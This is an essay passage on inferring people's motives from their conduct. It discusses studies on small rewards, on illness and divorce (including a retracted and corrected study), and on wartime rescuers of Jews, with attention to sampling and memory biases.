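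Small amounts may be particularly harmful. In another experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini paid students a flat 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an intelligence test. Students who were also promised a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those offered nothing extra. The tiny payment seems to have made them think of the test as badly paid work. But this can't fully explain when small rewards do harm, since people still gave blood for a T-shirt, which isn't worth much.

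Haifa's parents may instead have learned from the fine how lenient the day-care managers were, without losing any goodwill. Rewards for giving blood or getting vaccinated don't teach people anything similar, because nobody had threatened to punish them for staying away. If this explanation is right, the studies don't conflict.

### When a husband or wife becomes ill

Illness changes many of people's reasons for staying together. A sick wife may be less cheerful and less able to work, and she can do less for her husband while needing more from him.

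In 2015 Amelia Karraker and Kenzie Latham reported that older American couples were more likely to divorce after the wife became seriously ill, but not after the husband did. Many newspapers repeated this. Other researchers failed to reproduce the result, and Karraker and Latham discovered that they had counted people who dropped out of the survey as divorced. They retracted the article and published a corrected version, in which, among wives' illnesses, only heart problems were linked to divorce.

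Mistakenly counting couples who drop out of a survey as divorced can make illness look more dangerous to marriage than it is, because ill people often stop answering surveys. Suppose 5 of every 100 couples divorce whether or not the wife is ill, but another 15 drop out if she is ill and only 5 if she is well. Counting the dropouts as divorced would give a divorce rate of 20% for couples with an ill wife and 10% for the others.

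In *Partners' health and silver splits in Europe*, Vignoli, Alderotti and Tomassini (2025) found a similar difference between men and women when they studied "silver splits", or separations after the age of 50. Couples were more likely to separate if the man was well and the woman was in poor health or had severe difficulty with everyday activities. The risk didn't change significantly if only the man was ill. The link between health and separation seemed weaker among older couples.

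Vignoli and colleagues suggest that men find it harder than women to cope with a partner's declining health. That may be so, but an ill woman may also leave a man who looks after her badly, or an unhappy relationship may have harmed her health in the first place. Some women may stay with an ill husband because they can't afford to live alone.

Even if illness raises the risk of separation, most couples may still stay together. If 1 couple in 100 separated when both partners were well and 2 in 100 when the woman was ill, illness would have doubled the risk, but 98 in 100 couples would still be together. Some of the men in those couples presumably enjoyed their wives' energy and good spirits, and stayed after these had gone.

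Records of who separated are only a rough guide to which men looked after their sick wives, and they don't show the men's motives. A man may move out and still drive his former wife to hospital every week, while another stays married and leaves all the nursing to their daughter. Those who do look after a sick wife may love her, or they may act from duty, like Kant's grieving philanthropist.

### People who hid Jews

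Someone who hid a Jewish family during the Second World War risked losing almost everything. In occupied Poland, the Germans threatened to kill anyone who helped Jews, and sometimes killed the helper's family too. The danger could last for years, and rescuers could have ended it at any time by sending away the people they were hiding.

The American political scientist Kristen Monroe interviewed rescuers decades after the war, and published several of these conversations in *The Hand of Compassion* (2004). The rescuers often told her that they had no choice. This can't be literally true, since most people in the same position did nothing. They seem to have meant that once someone needed their help, they didn't see refusing as an option. Monroe thought this came from seeing themselves and other people as members of one human family, not from weighing up reasons.

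Echoes & Reflections' *Those Who Dared to Rescue* (2021), a handout for schools, gives a similar account. It explains that rescuers didn't overthink their decisions and saw people who might die where others saw Jews. Most didn't consider themselves heroes, and many said they had only done what they should have.

These rescuers resemble Ruth more than the helper in the envelope game. After a month of hiding four people in the attic, they knew well what they were risking, even though they may not have weighed the risk on the first night.

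The evidence about conduct is hard to dismiss. Some people kept helping others for a long time, against almost every interest they had. The evidence about motive is less clear, because it consists mostly of what rescuers said about themselves. A rescuer who said "I had no choice" might have felt bound by duty or been unable to bear seeing a child sent away, and many may have felt both.

Rescuers may also misremember how they decided. By the time Monroe met them, they had lived with their decision for decades and had often told the story many times. A woman who lay awake for a week before agreeing to hide a family might later remember that she had never hesitated, because by then she couldn't imagine having refused. She could easily forget or leave out quarrels with a frightened husband or an abandoned plan to send the family away.

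Studying only people who helped also makes it hard to know what was special about them. Monroe later interviewed bystanders, and some said they had had no choice either, because one person could do nothing against the Nazis. So the feeling of having no choice can't by itself explain why some people helped.

The rescuers researchers can find are also an unusual group. Researchers could not interview those whom the Germans caught and killed, and people who hid a family for three months and then lost their nerve rarely came forward. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, honours rescuers only if they didn't demand payment, so its lists leave out people who hid Jews for money, including some who turned them out when the money was gone. Anyone who studied only honoured rescuers would conclude that people who began to help nearly always carried on, and did so for good reasons, partly because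 those who didn't are missing from the lists.

### The importance of being asked

Federico Varese and Meir Yaish avoided some of these problems by comparing rescuers with people who hadn't helped. In *The importance of being asked*, they argue that earlier researchers had concentrated on motives and said too little about opportunity. Someone who wanted to help might not know any Jews in hiding, or how to hide them. A stranger who came to the door might be an informer, and helping the wrong person could be fatal.

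Varese and Yaish found that a direct request for help gave willing people something definite to do. To guard against informers, people helped those they already knew or those sent by someone they trusted. Varese and Yaish conclude that more people were capable of helping than did.

This finding is mainly about conduct, but it also affects what we can infer about motive. If a man hid nobody, but nobody came to his door, we can infer very little about whether he cared. Rescuers who needed to be asked did not necessarily care less than those who offered, because need is a reason to help only for someone who knows about it, and people often find out by being asked.

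However, families looking for a hiding place would try the people they thought most likely to say yes, so those who were asked were probably kinder or braver than average. People who turned a family away may also have forgotten it, or preferred not to tell an interviewer. Both would make asking seem to have more effect than it did. The difference in helping would be better evidence if families had knocked on doors at random, as some must have done when they had nobody left to trust.
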